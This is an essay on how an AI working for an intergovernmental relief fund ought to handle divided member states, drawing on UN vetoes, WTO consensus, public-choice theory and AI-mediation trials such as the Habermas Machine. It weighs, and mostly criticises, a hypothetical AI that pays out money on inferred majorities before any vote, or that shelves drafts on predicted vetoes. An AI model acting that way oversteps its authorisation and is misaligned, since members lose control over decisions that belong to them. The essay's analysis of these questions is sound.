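The best argument for going further is that waiting can do more harm than a wrong guess. If ten governments have put their request in writing, a meeting in five days will probably confirm what everybody already knows. Meanwhile, the people who need shelter go without it, and a later payment cannot make up for an avoidable death. If a payment turned out to be a mistake, the fund's members could replace the money.

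Formal procedure can also give a few members more power than the voting rule is meant to give them. Suppose the fund could hold a meeting only if twelve members attended. The four objectors could then block a vote they expected to lose by staying away, because only eleven members would be left. An AI that insisted on a vote would in effect help the four veto what the majority wanted.

According to the encyclopaedia article *Majority Rule*, Rousseau wanted more than a bare majority for important decisions unless there was too little time. Urgency could therefore lower the number of votes a decision needed, but the members would still have to cast them.

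### What a count of letters leaves out

Governments also bargain over their votes. A government that writes "pay now" might, at a meeting, demand independent monitors or trade its vote for support on another matter. The objectors might drop their opposition if the decision stated that it implied nothing about who owns the territory. An AI that pays on the basis of the letters removes the reason to negotiate. Ten governments that all want to pay may also disagree about how much to send and through which aid agencies, in which case no single proposal has ten supporters.

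Members also change position, and a narrow majority can fail even when each member's vote is forecast well. If each of the ten is 95 per cent likely to vote as it wrote, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 per cent. If the silent member has an even chance of voting in favour, the chance of reaching ten votes rises to about 76 per cent, so an AI that predicted a majority would still be wrong almost one time in four.

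If the money goes missing, it would be hard to hold anybody to account. Governments that vote for a payment have to answer for it at home, but governments that only wrote letters could say they expected a debate and would have attached conditions, and the secretariat could blame the model. Members would also learn to tailor their letters to the model, exaggerating their support or sending objections they did not mean in order to get something in return. Their letters would then be less reliable evidence of how they would vote.

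A faster vote would answer the argument from urgency in many emergencies. The IMF's rules let its Governors vote without meeting when a matter cannot wait. The Executive Board sends them a motion by rapid means and sets a period for replies. The motion fails unless a majority of the Governors, with two-thirds of the total voting power, reply. An AI could make this vote much faster by translating the motion, checking who sent each reply and reminding members that have not replied.

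A large enough minority could still defeat a ballot like this by not replying. Members could deal with that in advance by adopting an emergency rule, for instance that the head of the secretariat may spend up to $2 million on shelter once ten members have agreed in writing to the same text. Ten letters would then be enough because the members had decided so, and the AI would not need to infer anything. Such a rule avoids most of the objections above, although members would have to agree on it before they knew whose emergency it would be used for.

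### Ten letters and a flood

An AI that acts for a majority only once its position has been adopted would handle the flood much like one that follows only adopted decisions, but it would push harder for a vote. It would combine the ten requests into one draft decision and ask the silent government for its position before the meeting. Members could not vote by correspondence, because the fund's rules require them to vote at a meeting. If the head of the secretariat has the authority to decide instead, the ten letters would be a reason to approve the payment sooner.

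An AI with permission to act on inferred majorities would pay on the day the tenth letter arrived. To limit the damage from a wrong inference, its designers could have it ask all ten governments to confirm the same text, notify the other five before any money left the account, and spend only enough on tents and food to last until the meeting. If one of the ten then abstained at the meeting and the silent member stayed away, the proposal would fail with nine votes. By then, people in the territory would have received five days of shelter that the fund's members had not authorised.

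## The view that the AI should act only when no member objects

A more cautious AI would act in the body's name only if no member objected. It would then not make the relief fund's payment, because four letters opposed it, even though ten were in favour. Supporters of this view argue that states have no authority over one another except what each has accepted, so spending common money needs every member's agreement. They can hold this view without thinking that the four governments are right about the payment.

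### Why one refusal could be enough

International bodies usually treat their members as legal equals. The Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO’s consensus-based decision-making process work?* connects the consensus rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to the sovereign equality of its 166 members. If no state ranks above another, 165 of them cannot give orders to the last one just because they outnumber it. They need its consent, which it can also give in advance by agreeing to a voting rule under which it may lose.

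There is also a practical reason for this view. Most of these bodies have no police and cannot collect money by force, so a government that loses a vote can ignore the decision, stop paying or leave. A government has less reason to undermine a decision it has accepted, even grudgingly.

The UN's founders combined this concern with a lesson from the League of Nations, where any member of the Council could block action and often did. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the great powers argued in 1945 that nobody could expect them to take on peace and security duties under decisions they had not agreed to. The founders therefore kept the veto but limited it to five states. Some delegations complained that this violated sovereign equality. The American senator Tom Connally tore up his copy of the draft Charter and told them they could go home and report that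 they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter.

The two reasons support different rules. If equality matters, every member's objection counts the same, but if compliance matters most, only objections from members whose refusal would wreck the decision count. An AI that gave extra weight to a powerful member's objection, where the body's rules do not, would be giving that member a veto the rules don't provide.

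### The price of agreement

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that taxes and spending can be justified only if they have unanimous approval. Those who benefit from a programme would then have to pay for it, as Econlib's *James M. Buchanan* explains. Buchanan, an American economist, translated Wicksell's essay and later wrote *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) with Gordon Tullock. In it, they ask which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the votes will be about.

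*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter available on Econlib, compares two costs. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions others make against its wishes. They fall as more members are required to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because any member can then block a decision that would harm it. Decision costs are the time and effort a member spends reaching agreement, and they rise as more members must agree.

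The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs ten of fifteen members and one of them demands too much, its supporters can seek another member's vote. If it needs all fifteen, no member is replaceable, so each can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn members to get the rewards.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. Suppose a member of the relief fund expects these costs, in invented figures:

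| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| 8 | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| 10 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| 13 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| 15 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Requiring ten members gives the lowest total here. But if the votes concerned disputed borders, and a lost vote hurt twenty times as much, unanimity would have the lowest total, at 120, compared with 200 for thirteen members and 575 for ten. Buchanan and Tullock likewise recommended stricter rules for decisions that could severely damage a member. It is hard to judge how much a lost vote on the flood payment would hurt, because the ten governments may think the vote is about tents while the four think it is about a border.

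Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, observes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of reaching a decision mattered. An AI that settled every question alone would come close to that, saving the members a great deal of negotiation but exposing all of them to decisions they opposed.

The theory does not support unanimity for every decision. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that members could all agree in advance to let fewer than all of them decide. This counts against having an AI act only when no member objects. The relief fund's members joined under a rule that lets ten votes at a meeting decide if consensus fails, so the four objectors have already consented to losing such a vote. An AI that refused to pay after a valid vote would override that consent. The members have not, however,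 consented to a payment based on ten letters instead of a vote at a meeting.

### The veto in the Security Council

A permanent member of the Security Council can block a substantive decision only by voting against it. If it abstains or stays away, the decision still passes with nine votes. In May 1992, the Council imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia by 13 votes to none while China, a permanent member, abstained. Abstaining lets a government show that it dislikes a text without taking responsibility for stopping it.

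Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, and no member can veto them. The Council can therefore change its agenda or invite a speaker over a permanent member's objection. In February 2022, eleven members called an emergency session of the General Assembly on Ukraine even though Russia voted against it.

Someone still has to decide whether a matter is procedural. In 1945, the great powers claimed that a permanent member could veto that decision too, so it could first block a finding that a matter was procedural and then block the proposal itself. Other states never accepted this "double veto", and no permanent member has used it since 1959.

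An AI that decides which of its own tasks are routine can limit what members get to object to. If it classes a new aid route as routine, the route may go ahead before any member can object, even if it crosses a contested border. To prevent this, members could write the list of routine tasks themselves and have the AI treat any other task as open to objection.

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes cast by the permanent members against 264 draft resolutions and amendments by the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155, and the United States 94. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 1989. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 47 in the ten years to 2024, compared with 36 in the 25 years before.

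### Objections that nobody has made yet

These numbers leave out proposals that their sponsors dropped after a private threat of a veto, which diplomats call a pocket veto. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* list gives the date, the draft and the vetoing state only for vetoes that were cast. Security Council Report lists documenting pocket vetoes as one option for limiting the harm that vetoes do.

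An AI could produce pocket vetoes without any member threatening a veto. Staff might ask it which drafts have a chance of passing, and it could predict each member's reaction from decades of voting records. Suppose that permanent members would veto 10 of 100 drafts, that the other 90 would pass, and that the AI predicts 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 18 drafts as likely to be vetoed, nine of them wrongly. If staff shelved all 18, half of them would otherwise have become decisions.

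Even if an AI is right that a government expects to object, the government may still abstain, as China has often done when Russia alone cast a veto. By quietly dropping the proposal, the AI also spares the member from having to object openly and answer for it.

A predicted objection should therefore not count as a veto. The AI can tell a drafter privately that a paragraph is likely to meet resistance, as long as it keeps the paragraph in and lets people decide whether to table it. Objections in letters should not count as vetoes either, unless the rules let members object in writing.

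### Consensus and silence

Any WTO member can block a decision, but only if it attends the meeting and objects. The WTO's founding agreement generally provides for a vote if consensus fails, as Naidu explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), but in practice members have kept seeking consensus.

The difficulty grows with the number of members. If each of fifteen members independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal has an 86 per cent chance of passing. With 166 members, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Real objections are not independent, since governments consult one another and a hesitant member may keep quiet if nobody else complains. Still, a rule that works for a small fund may stop a large body from deciding much.

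Some WTO decisions can be made only by consensus, with no option to vote instead. One is the appointment of members to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It spoke for 132 members, about 80 per cent of the total, but the United States again refused. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* described the refusals as a six-year blockade. Governments that lose a case can still appeal, but the Appellate Body has no judges to hear them.

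The American position also rests on consent. The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that are not in the WTO's agreements, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. If the complaint is right, blocking appointments protects a state against an agent that has exceeded its mandate. Either way, the other members lose their appeals court, including those that never benefited from the disputed rulings.

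Several governments have proposed making it harder for a member to block a decision. The European Union and Switzerland have suggested that members could ask an objector for reasons, or set its objection aside, if it would not have to carry out the decision and had no interest at stake. Australia has suggested that only sustained opposition should count on procedural matters. The African Group, the least developed countries and India defend the present wording of the consensus rule. Their position is strong because, as Naidu points out, an amendment to the rule takes effect only if all members accept it. The UN veto has the same protection, since a Charter amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members.

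An AI could usefully ask objectors for their reasons and circulate the answers. It should not decide whether a reason is good enough, because it would then be deciding whether the member has a veto.

Many bodies also make written decisions through a silence procedure. The chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text passes unless a member "breaks silence" by objecting in time. This avoids a meeting, but silence is weak evidence of agreement, since a delegation may have no instructions from its capital.

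Fast drafting could weaken that evidence. If an AI helped a secretariat send out forty texts a week, a large mission could read them all, but a mission with three diplomats probably could not, and its silence would then mean very little. The AI could at least check that every delegation has received the text in a language it works in, and tell the chair how many other deadlines fall in the same week. The relief fund's silent member has not consented in this way, since nobody has sent it a text or set a deadline.

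### Who gains when nothing happens

When a member blocks a decision, the existing situation continues. A rule that requires everyone's agreement therefore favours the members who are content with that situation.

Buchanan and Tullock counted the losses from blocked agreements among decision costs. They also thought compensation could solve much of the problem. In their example, factory smoke harms the people living nearby. The residents could tax themselves to subsidise equipment that removes the smoke, and everybody would agree to the plan if the residents valued clean air more than the equipment cost.

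But in that solution the residents pay the factory. If the air were clean to begin with and the factory needed the residents' permission to pollute, the factory would have to pay them. Unanimity protects each side from becoming worse off than it is now, even if the present distribution is unfair. In the relief fund, ten governments might have to buy the consent of four, while the people who need shelter have no seat in the negotiations and nothing to offer in exchange for consent.

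When a mandate has no end date, a single objection can prolong an action instead of preventing it. The legal scholar David Caron examined this "reverse veto" in the Security Council in 1993. The sanctions on Yugoslavia were to last until the Council found that the country had complied with its demands. The Council could adopt the sanctions only if none of its five permanent members voted against them. Once they were in force, any one of the five could keep them going by vetoing the finding that would end them.

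The mandate of the UN experts monitoring sanctions on Iran expired after Russia and China vetoed an extension in September 2026. The sanctions are still in effect, as Lederer (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

The WTO uses both defaults, sometimes at the same meeting. At a meeting in November 2026, the United States objected to the Appellate Body appointments and to Brazil's request for a panel to examine American tariffs. It can block the appointments indefinitely, but it can delay the panel only once. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the WTO's dispute rules require a panel unless every member present, including Brazil, agrees not to have one.

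The rule "act only when no member objects" is incomplete for an AI because it doesn't specify what counts as acting. Suppose the relief fund has approved monthly payments to a camp and one member objects in the fourth month. If each payment counts as a new act, the AI must stop paying. But if stopping counts as the act, the AI must keep paying, because the ten or so members that support the camp will object to stopping. The AI has to take the default from the decision that set up the payments, so members who care whether payments continue after an objection should specify that in the decision.

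### Ways around a veto

The General Assembly has two ways to respond when a veto stops the Security Council, and neither cancels the veto. The first, the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace on which the permanent members cannot agree, in an emergency session if necessary, and recommend what states should do. In 1956, after Britain and France used their vetoes over the Suez crisis, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a UN force to supervise it. States had used the procedure eleven times by 2022.

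The Assembly can only recommend such measures, whereas the Security Council can order them. States that follow an Assembly recommendation to send troops or impose sanctions do so by choice. Someone who believes in consent can accept this, since a state that objects cannot stop the others but does not have to join them.

The second response is a compulsory debate. Since April 2022, the Assembly's president has had to call a meeting within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session on the same subject is under way. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) calls this the first time a UN body has acted to modify the use of the veto. After each debate, the president sends the Council a summary. After the veto on the Iran experts, the Assembly met on the tenth working day. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports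 that China defended its vote there and that the European Union's delegate argued that no state should keep the Council from functioning.

The debate has not stopped states from using the veto, but it does make them explain themselves to every other member, which a pocket veto lets them avoid. It also gives the secretariat a standing instruction that takes effect whenever a state casts a veto. An AI could then prepare the notice of the meeting at once, even if the vetoing state would prefer no discussion.

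### A veto over single steps

Suppose members approve a programme without objection, and one of them later objects to a particular truck, supplier or payment. A defender of the no-objection rule might say that the member agreed to a general aim, not to this step. Mandates are often vague, so this will sometimes be true.

But if every step needs everyone's agreement, few programmes will finish. If each of the fifteen members independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to any given step, a programme of twenty steps has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without an objection. A member that disliked the programme but did not want to oppose it publicly could also agree to it and then block it by objecting to individual steps.

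This kind of control has a precedent. In the 1990s, the Security Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other civilian goods, and any member of the committee supervising the sanctions could put a contract on hold. The members that did so, mostly the United States, feared that Iraq would use some of the goods for weapons. The holds also delayed goods that Iraqi civilians needed. Committee members had this power because the Council had given it to them, not because they had written letters to the staff.

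An AI can follow the same distinction. If the members have reserved certain steps, such as payments above a set amount, it waits for their agreement before taking them. Otherwise, it refers an objection to the head of the secretariat, who may have a good reason to pause that step, and continues with the others. An objection deserves more weight if it contains new facts, such as that an armed group has seized the warehouse, but those facts would matter just as much if they came from someone who doesn't represent a member, such as a truck driver.

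### One objector with a veto

If the view were applied strictly, the relief fund's AI would hold the payment because of the four letters, and would refuse to pay even after ten members had voted for it at a meeting. In a more defensible version, the AI seeks consensus first and accepts the vote when consensus fails.

Suppose the rules give one of the four objectors a veto like those in the Security Council. If that member votes against the payment at the meeting, the payment fails, even if the other fourteen members support it. If it abstains and the ten vote as they wrote, the payment passes. The AI should therefore not treat the member's letter as a veto or advise the head to cancel the meeting.

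When the mandate expires could matter more than the letter. If the existing mandate lets the head approve the payment, there is no new decision to veto, and the objector would need ten votes to stop the money but has four. If the mandate expired last week, the same government could veto its renewal and end all the fund's flood relief, including in places that nobody disputes.

The ten governments could then pool their own money outside the fund. Some WTO members have done something similar by agreeing to settle appeals through arbitration among themselves while the Appellate Body is not functioning. The ten might want the fund's AI to send out the money, since it already has the supplier lists and bank details. Naidu notes that a plan for WTO organs to service agreements made outside the WTO raises questions about the institution's authority. The relief fund would face the same questions,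 because the AI belongs to all fifteen members and five have not agreed to lend it.

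## The view that the AI should help members reach agreement

A mediator would read the relief fund's fourteen letters as opening positions. Anyone who counts the letters, sets them aside or treats them as vetoes assumes that the governments won't change their positions. On this view, the AI should look for a text that all fifteen members can accept, even if none of them has proposed it yet, rather than pick a side or wait for one to win.

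### Deals that the parties miss

*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg 2006) gives two reasons negotiations can fail. Sometimes no agreement would leave every party better off than it would be without one. At other times such an agreement exists, but the parties never find it because each, to get better terms, has hidden what it would accept.

Suppose the ten governments publicly ask for $5 million but would settle for $2 million. The four say they will accept nothing, but would privately tolerate $3 million if an independent aid agency spent it. Both sides could accept any sum between $2 million and $3 million on that condition, but neither wants to be the first to say so. A mediator who hears both in confidence can propose $2.5 million. If the four really would accept nothing, no deal is possible, and the members have to decide by their voting rule.

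### One draft that everybody criticises

Mediators often use a single negotiating text, a method that Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised in *Getting to Yes* (1981). The mediator asks each party what it needs, then writes a draft that belongs to none of them. The parties are not asked to accept the draft, only to say what is wrong with it, and the mediator keeps revising it until further changes no longer help. Each party then accepts or rejects the whole text. This avoids a series of separate concessions and leaves only one draft to review. If fifteen members each tabled their own, there would be 105 pairs of drafts to compare.

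In September 1978, the American president Jimmy Carter hosted Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David. Within days Sadat and Begin were no longer speaking, and Carter carried proposals between them, as DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes* recounts. According to The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, Israel's attorney general suggested that the Americans write their own draft as a basis for the talks. Begin and Sadat signed an agreement after 23 drafts.

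The UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, used the method with some 150 states. In 1975 its president asked the chairs of the three main committees to write an "informal single negotiating text", which bound no delegation. Delegates revised it for years into what became most of the convention, and they put off voting for as long as consensus seemed possible. At the end the United States asked for a vote, and the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

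### The power of whoever holds the pen

States let a chair control the order of business and summarise the results because talks among many parties would otherwise stall. Chairs also hear things in private that the parties do not tell one another. Tallberg's theory predicts that chairs will use these advantages both for the group and for themselves. In a 2004 article, Tallberg tested the theory on the European Union, including the treaty talks that France chaired in 2000. The resulting Treaty of Nice gave France as many votes in the Council as Germany, which had over 20 million more people.

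At the law of the sea conference in 1977, Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, changed wording that delegates had worked out in long informal talks. The United States rejected the result. The conference then decided that no chair could revise the text on their own initiative. A revision had to come out of the negotiations or have widespread and substantial support in the plenary.

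That rule would suit an AI very well, because its training or instructions from staff can bias a draft, and the first sum it writes down may influence all the later ones. The AI could link every change to the comment that prompted it and list its own suggestions separately. It could show the link to a confidential comment only to the member that made the comment.

Members also have to want a mediator. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue that climate negotiators let a chair go beyond running meetings only if they believe the chair is competent and acts in everyone's interest. An AI would need the same permission, and members should be able to withdraw it.

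### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It resembles the single-text method, with a simulated election in the middle:

1. Each participant writes an opinion in private.
2. A language model writes many candidate group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
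4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates. The rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank these candidates themselves and criticise the winner in private.
6. The system writes revised statements in light of the criticism, and the participants choose again.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The questions included whether to lower the voting age to 16. In one experiment with 439 people, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. These mediators had some training but were not professionals,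 so we can't infer much from this result about how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after criticism to the first version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question widening by about eight percentage points on average. In one set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But in rounds that the human mediator won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine, so the method may matter more than the software.

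A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election. That is encouraging for an intergovernmental body, because members can inspect and choose a voting rule more easily than they can inspect a language model. The system counts rankings and ignores how strongly people say they feel, partly because participants could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating, as delegates would surely try to do.

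### Several statements instead of one

A single statement can hide a split in a group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses AI to write a short list of statements that together represent the group. If the group has *n* people and the list has *k* statements, any *n/k* people who share a view are entitled to have it represented on the list.

More precisely, the method divides people into nearly equal groups and assigns each group a statement. If at least *n/k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, the method guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement he or she rates that highly. It builds the list by finding the statement that would best satisfy some group of *n/k* people, judged by the group's least satisfied member. It assigns the statement to that group, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the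 rest.

For the relief fund, the four objectors are guaranteed a place only if the list has at least four statements. A view needs the support of five members to be guaranteed a place on a list of three, but the threshold falls to 3.75 on a list of four. A government whose view nobody shares would need a list of fifteen to be guaranteed a place.

The proof assumes that the language model finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly, so Fish and colleagues also ran a trial. They condensed 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy into five statements, then assigned each person in a second sample of 100 to one of the statements. In the second sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The trial did not bring the two sides of the abortion debate closer, and was not meant to.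 A chair could use a similar set of statements to see where members stand before anyone drafts a compromise.

### Trials closer to diplomacy

The trials closest to an intergovernmental negotiation each lack an important part of one. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn to set priorities and find common ground. In a survey afterwards, 91 per cent said they had gained insights they would otherwise have missed, and the reported time spent on coordination fell by 60 per cent. Both figures come from *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by the heads of the start-up that helped run the trial. African countries usually negotiate on climate as a group, so the trial tested coordination among allies more than mediation between opponents.

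At the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, delegates from more than 160 countries could use a free tool called NegotiateAI. It sorts governments' submissions by theme, compares their positions and tracks changes in the draft treaty. *Negotiate more effectively with AI*, by GIZ, the German development agency that built the tool, says that some delegations have two people to read the same material that dozens of staff read for other delegations. The tool can show a small delegation which countries might be partners, but it does not propose compromises. The Geneva talks ended without a treaty.

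The most demanding trial involved people from opposing sides of a real conflict, but no governments. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The organisers first held a separate round for each of three groups (Israeli Jews, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank), then a joint round with about 120 people. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. Software picked out the statements with support in every group, and a language model condensed them into shorter texts.

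People from each side reviewed the wording before a final vote that did not involve AI. Every published statement received at least 84 per cent agreement in each group, and the five demands to world leaders received at least 90 per cent. The top demand was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

One useful step in that process came from the human facilitators. Israeli participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line, and others feared this would rule out any discussion of its causes. The facilitators settled on a distinction between justifying the attack and explaining it. All the participants already worked for peace, so the percentages are weak evidence of what their governments would sign.

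Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI mediators are good at finding trades. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that an AI suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did in simulated disputes between a buyer and a seller. Sellers also gained more with the AI when the two sides valued the issues differently, which is when trades help most. Governments bargain over several issues at once too, but unlike a buyer and a seller, their negotiators may need a ministry's approval before they can close a deal.

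### Delegates cannot simply change their minds

Citizens in an experiment speak for themselves and can accept a statement as soon as it persuades them. A delegate may find a compromise reasonable but still have to oppose it until their government sends new instructions. The convergence in Tessler and colleagues' experiments may therefore not carry over to diplomats. Camp David also had an advantage over most UN meetings, since the leaders themselves were there.

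A defender of mediation can reply that the method does not depend on persuading the delegate. The AI can write a text for the delegate to send home, with a short explanation of what the government gains and gives up. Governments need time to answer, so the AI should allow days between drafts even if it can write the next one in seconds.

Letting an AI speak for each government would save that time, but the simulated governments might agree more easily than the real ones. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than those based on an interview with the user about the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began identically. Giving the agents longer profiles of their users did not make the opinions more distinctive.

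### Agreement on words alone

An AI that maximises approval has a reason to write texts that say very little. Konya and colleagues scored each statement partly by its support in the group that liked it least. Applied to three invented drafts for the relief fund, this score gives the following results:

| Draft | Ten supporters | Four objectors | Lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the territory's authorities $5 million now | 100% | 0% | 0% |
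| Pay an aid agency $2.5 million for shelter, without affecting any claim to the territory | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Express deep concern and support victims "as appropriate" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third draft wins, although it only repeats the mandate that the members already disagree about. Nobody gets a tent.

Human mediators face the same temptation. William Quandt, who was on Carter's team at Camp David, told The Cairo Review that whenever the Americans put in something tangible, Begin refused it and they had to weaken it. Carter also took a remark by Begin about settlements in the West Bank as a promise to stop building them, but Begin had promised only to make a decision. Quandt considers it a great failure that the Americans didn't check this before both sides signed. The accords settled the dispute between Egypt and Israel, but Quandt (2016) said the elaborate formula for Palestinian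 self-rule "has remained a dead letter".

Vague wording can be useful because it lets members cooperate on the rest of a text, but it leaves part of the dispute to those who carry the text out. To keep an AI from relying on it, the chair could list what any draft must contain, such as the sum, the recipient and the date, and have the AI discard drafts that leave these out. The AI could also ask each member privately what a disputed phrase requires. If the answers differ, it could tell the chair that the phrase needs work, without saying who answered what.

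Some members may not want to agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus can conflict with people's freedom to deliberate, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. More drafts will not help a government that refuses on principle. Repeated redrafting also favours delegations with enough staff to keep reading.

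### Views that drop out of a summary

Before an AI can write a compromise, it has to summarise what members want, and it may leave out some of their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote on ten questions. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a separate model on 3,600 human judgements and checked it against another 900. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views and also depended on the order in which the models received the opinions.

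The Habermas Machine did better on this point. In groups that disagreed, minorities averaged 29 per cent of members, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. But *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average. A draft could still leave out an objection from four governments, even if other minorities were well represented. Support for the initial majority's position also grew more often (in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds) than support for the minority's (20 to 26 per cent).

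The simplest protection is to ask each member whether the summary states its position correctly. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), an early study in the same line of research, found that people were more likely to reject a statement if the model had secretly ignored their opinions. Members can therefore often detect an omission if they have time to read the text. Another AI would be a poor substitute for them, because general-purpose models' ratings of summaries in the 2025 study correlated only weakly with people's ratings (below 0.4).

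In a body with fifteen members, the AI hardly needs to compress anything. It can give each government a paragraph, change the order of the paragraphs between versions, and put counts such as "ten to four" on a separate line. In a body with 193 members, the AI would have to group some positions, and each member should be able to see which group it is in and leave it.

### Secret limits

The Habermas Machine and Carter both heard each party separately, which mediators call caucusing. Parties are more candid in private, but the mediator then holds information that could ruin their bargaining position if it got out. If one objector tells the relief fund's AI that it could accept $3 million, and the next draft proposes exactly $3 million, the other members may guess the limit even though the AI kept its promise not to state it.

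A member could also extract the limit with innocent-looking questions. If the AI is willing to predict whether the objector would accept a given sum, a member who knows only that the limit lies between zero and $16 million can narrow it to a $1 million range in four questions, by halving the range each time. The AI should therefore refuse to predict for one member whether another would accept a sum, and should propose sums that it can justify on public grounds, such as the number of tents needed.

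Secrecy also conflicts with the open log that would let members supervise an AI that answers their questions, because a mediator cannot publish its private conversations. It could keep an open record of drafts and public comments, and a sealed record of each member's private conversations that only that member can read. The company that supplies the model should have no access to either. Testing is needed to establish whether current models can keep a secret under pressure. If they cannot, the AI should work only from positions that governments have shared with everyone in writing.

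Governments may also lie to the mediator. At a meeting in February 2026, the researcher Charlie Posniak named deliberate misrepresentation as one of the main technical problems for AI in negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*. A government that understates how much it would concede may get a more favorable draft, just as it might with a human mediator. The AI can make lying less rewarding by not splitting the difference between the figures governments give it.

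### A draft before the meeting

In the flood case, the AI would start only after the chair asked it to mediate and the members agreed. It would ask the four objectors whether they oppose the payment itself or what it might imply about the territory. It would ask the ten supporters whether they care most about the amount, the speed or the choice of recipient, and the silent government whether it has a view.

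Suppose three of the four mainly fear that a payment would amount to recognising the territory's authorities. The AI drafts a decision that gives $2.5 million to an independent aid agency for tents and food, identifies the area by its river rather than by either side's name, and states that the payment does not affect any claim. All fifteen members receive the draft at the same time, in their working languages, with two days to consult their capitals and reply. The AI revises it once and gives it to the chair with a list of the remaining objections.

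Both sides have reasons to take the offer seriously. The ten have no vote to spare, so one absence could defeat them. The four would lose if all ten turned up, and the decision would then lack the clause that protects their claim. At the meeting, the fourth objector could state its disagreement and let the text pass by consensus, or insist on a vote.

If the draft fails, mediation cannot settle the matter. The members must still vote, or the head of the secretariat must decide under the existing mandate if the rules allow it. The talks therefore need a deadline, or the four could keep asking for small changes while the water rises. The AI should also not delay a payment that the head can already approve, because better wording does not help people who are waiting for shelter.

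## What the AI should do when a mandate is vague or contradictory

It is unclear whether the head of the relief fund's secretariat can already approve the flood payment, because the fund supports flood victims "as appropriate" and the members never settled what that covers. Some may have accepted the phrase thinking it excluded disputed territories, and others thinking it included them.

### Wording that both sides can accept

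Diplomats often write vague phrases on purpose. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" before "territories". Israel has taken this to mean some of the territories, and Arab states have taken it to mean all of them. The French version, *des territoires occupés*, fits the Arab reading better. A drafting tool that added "the" to tidy the English would have undone the agreement.

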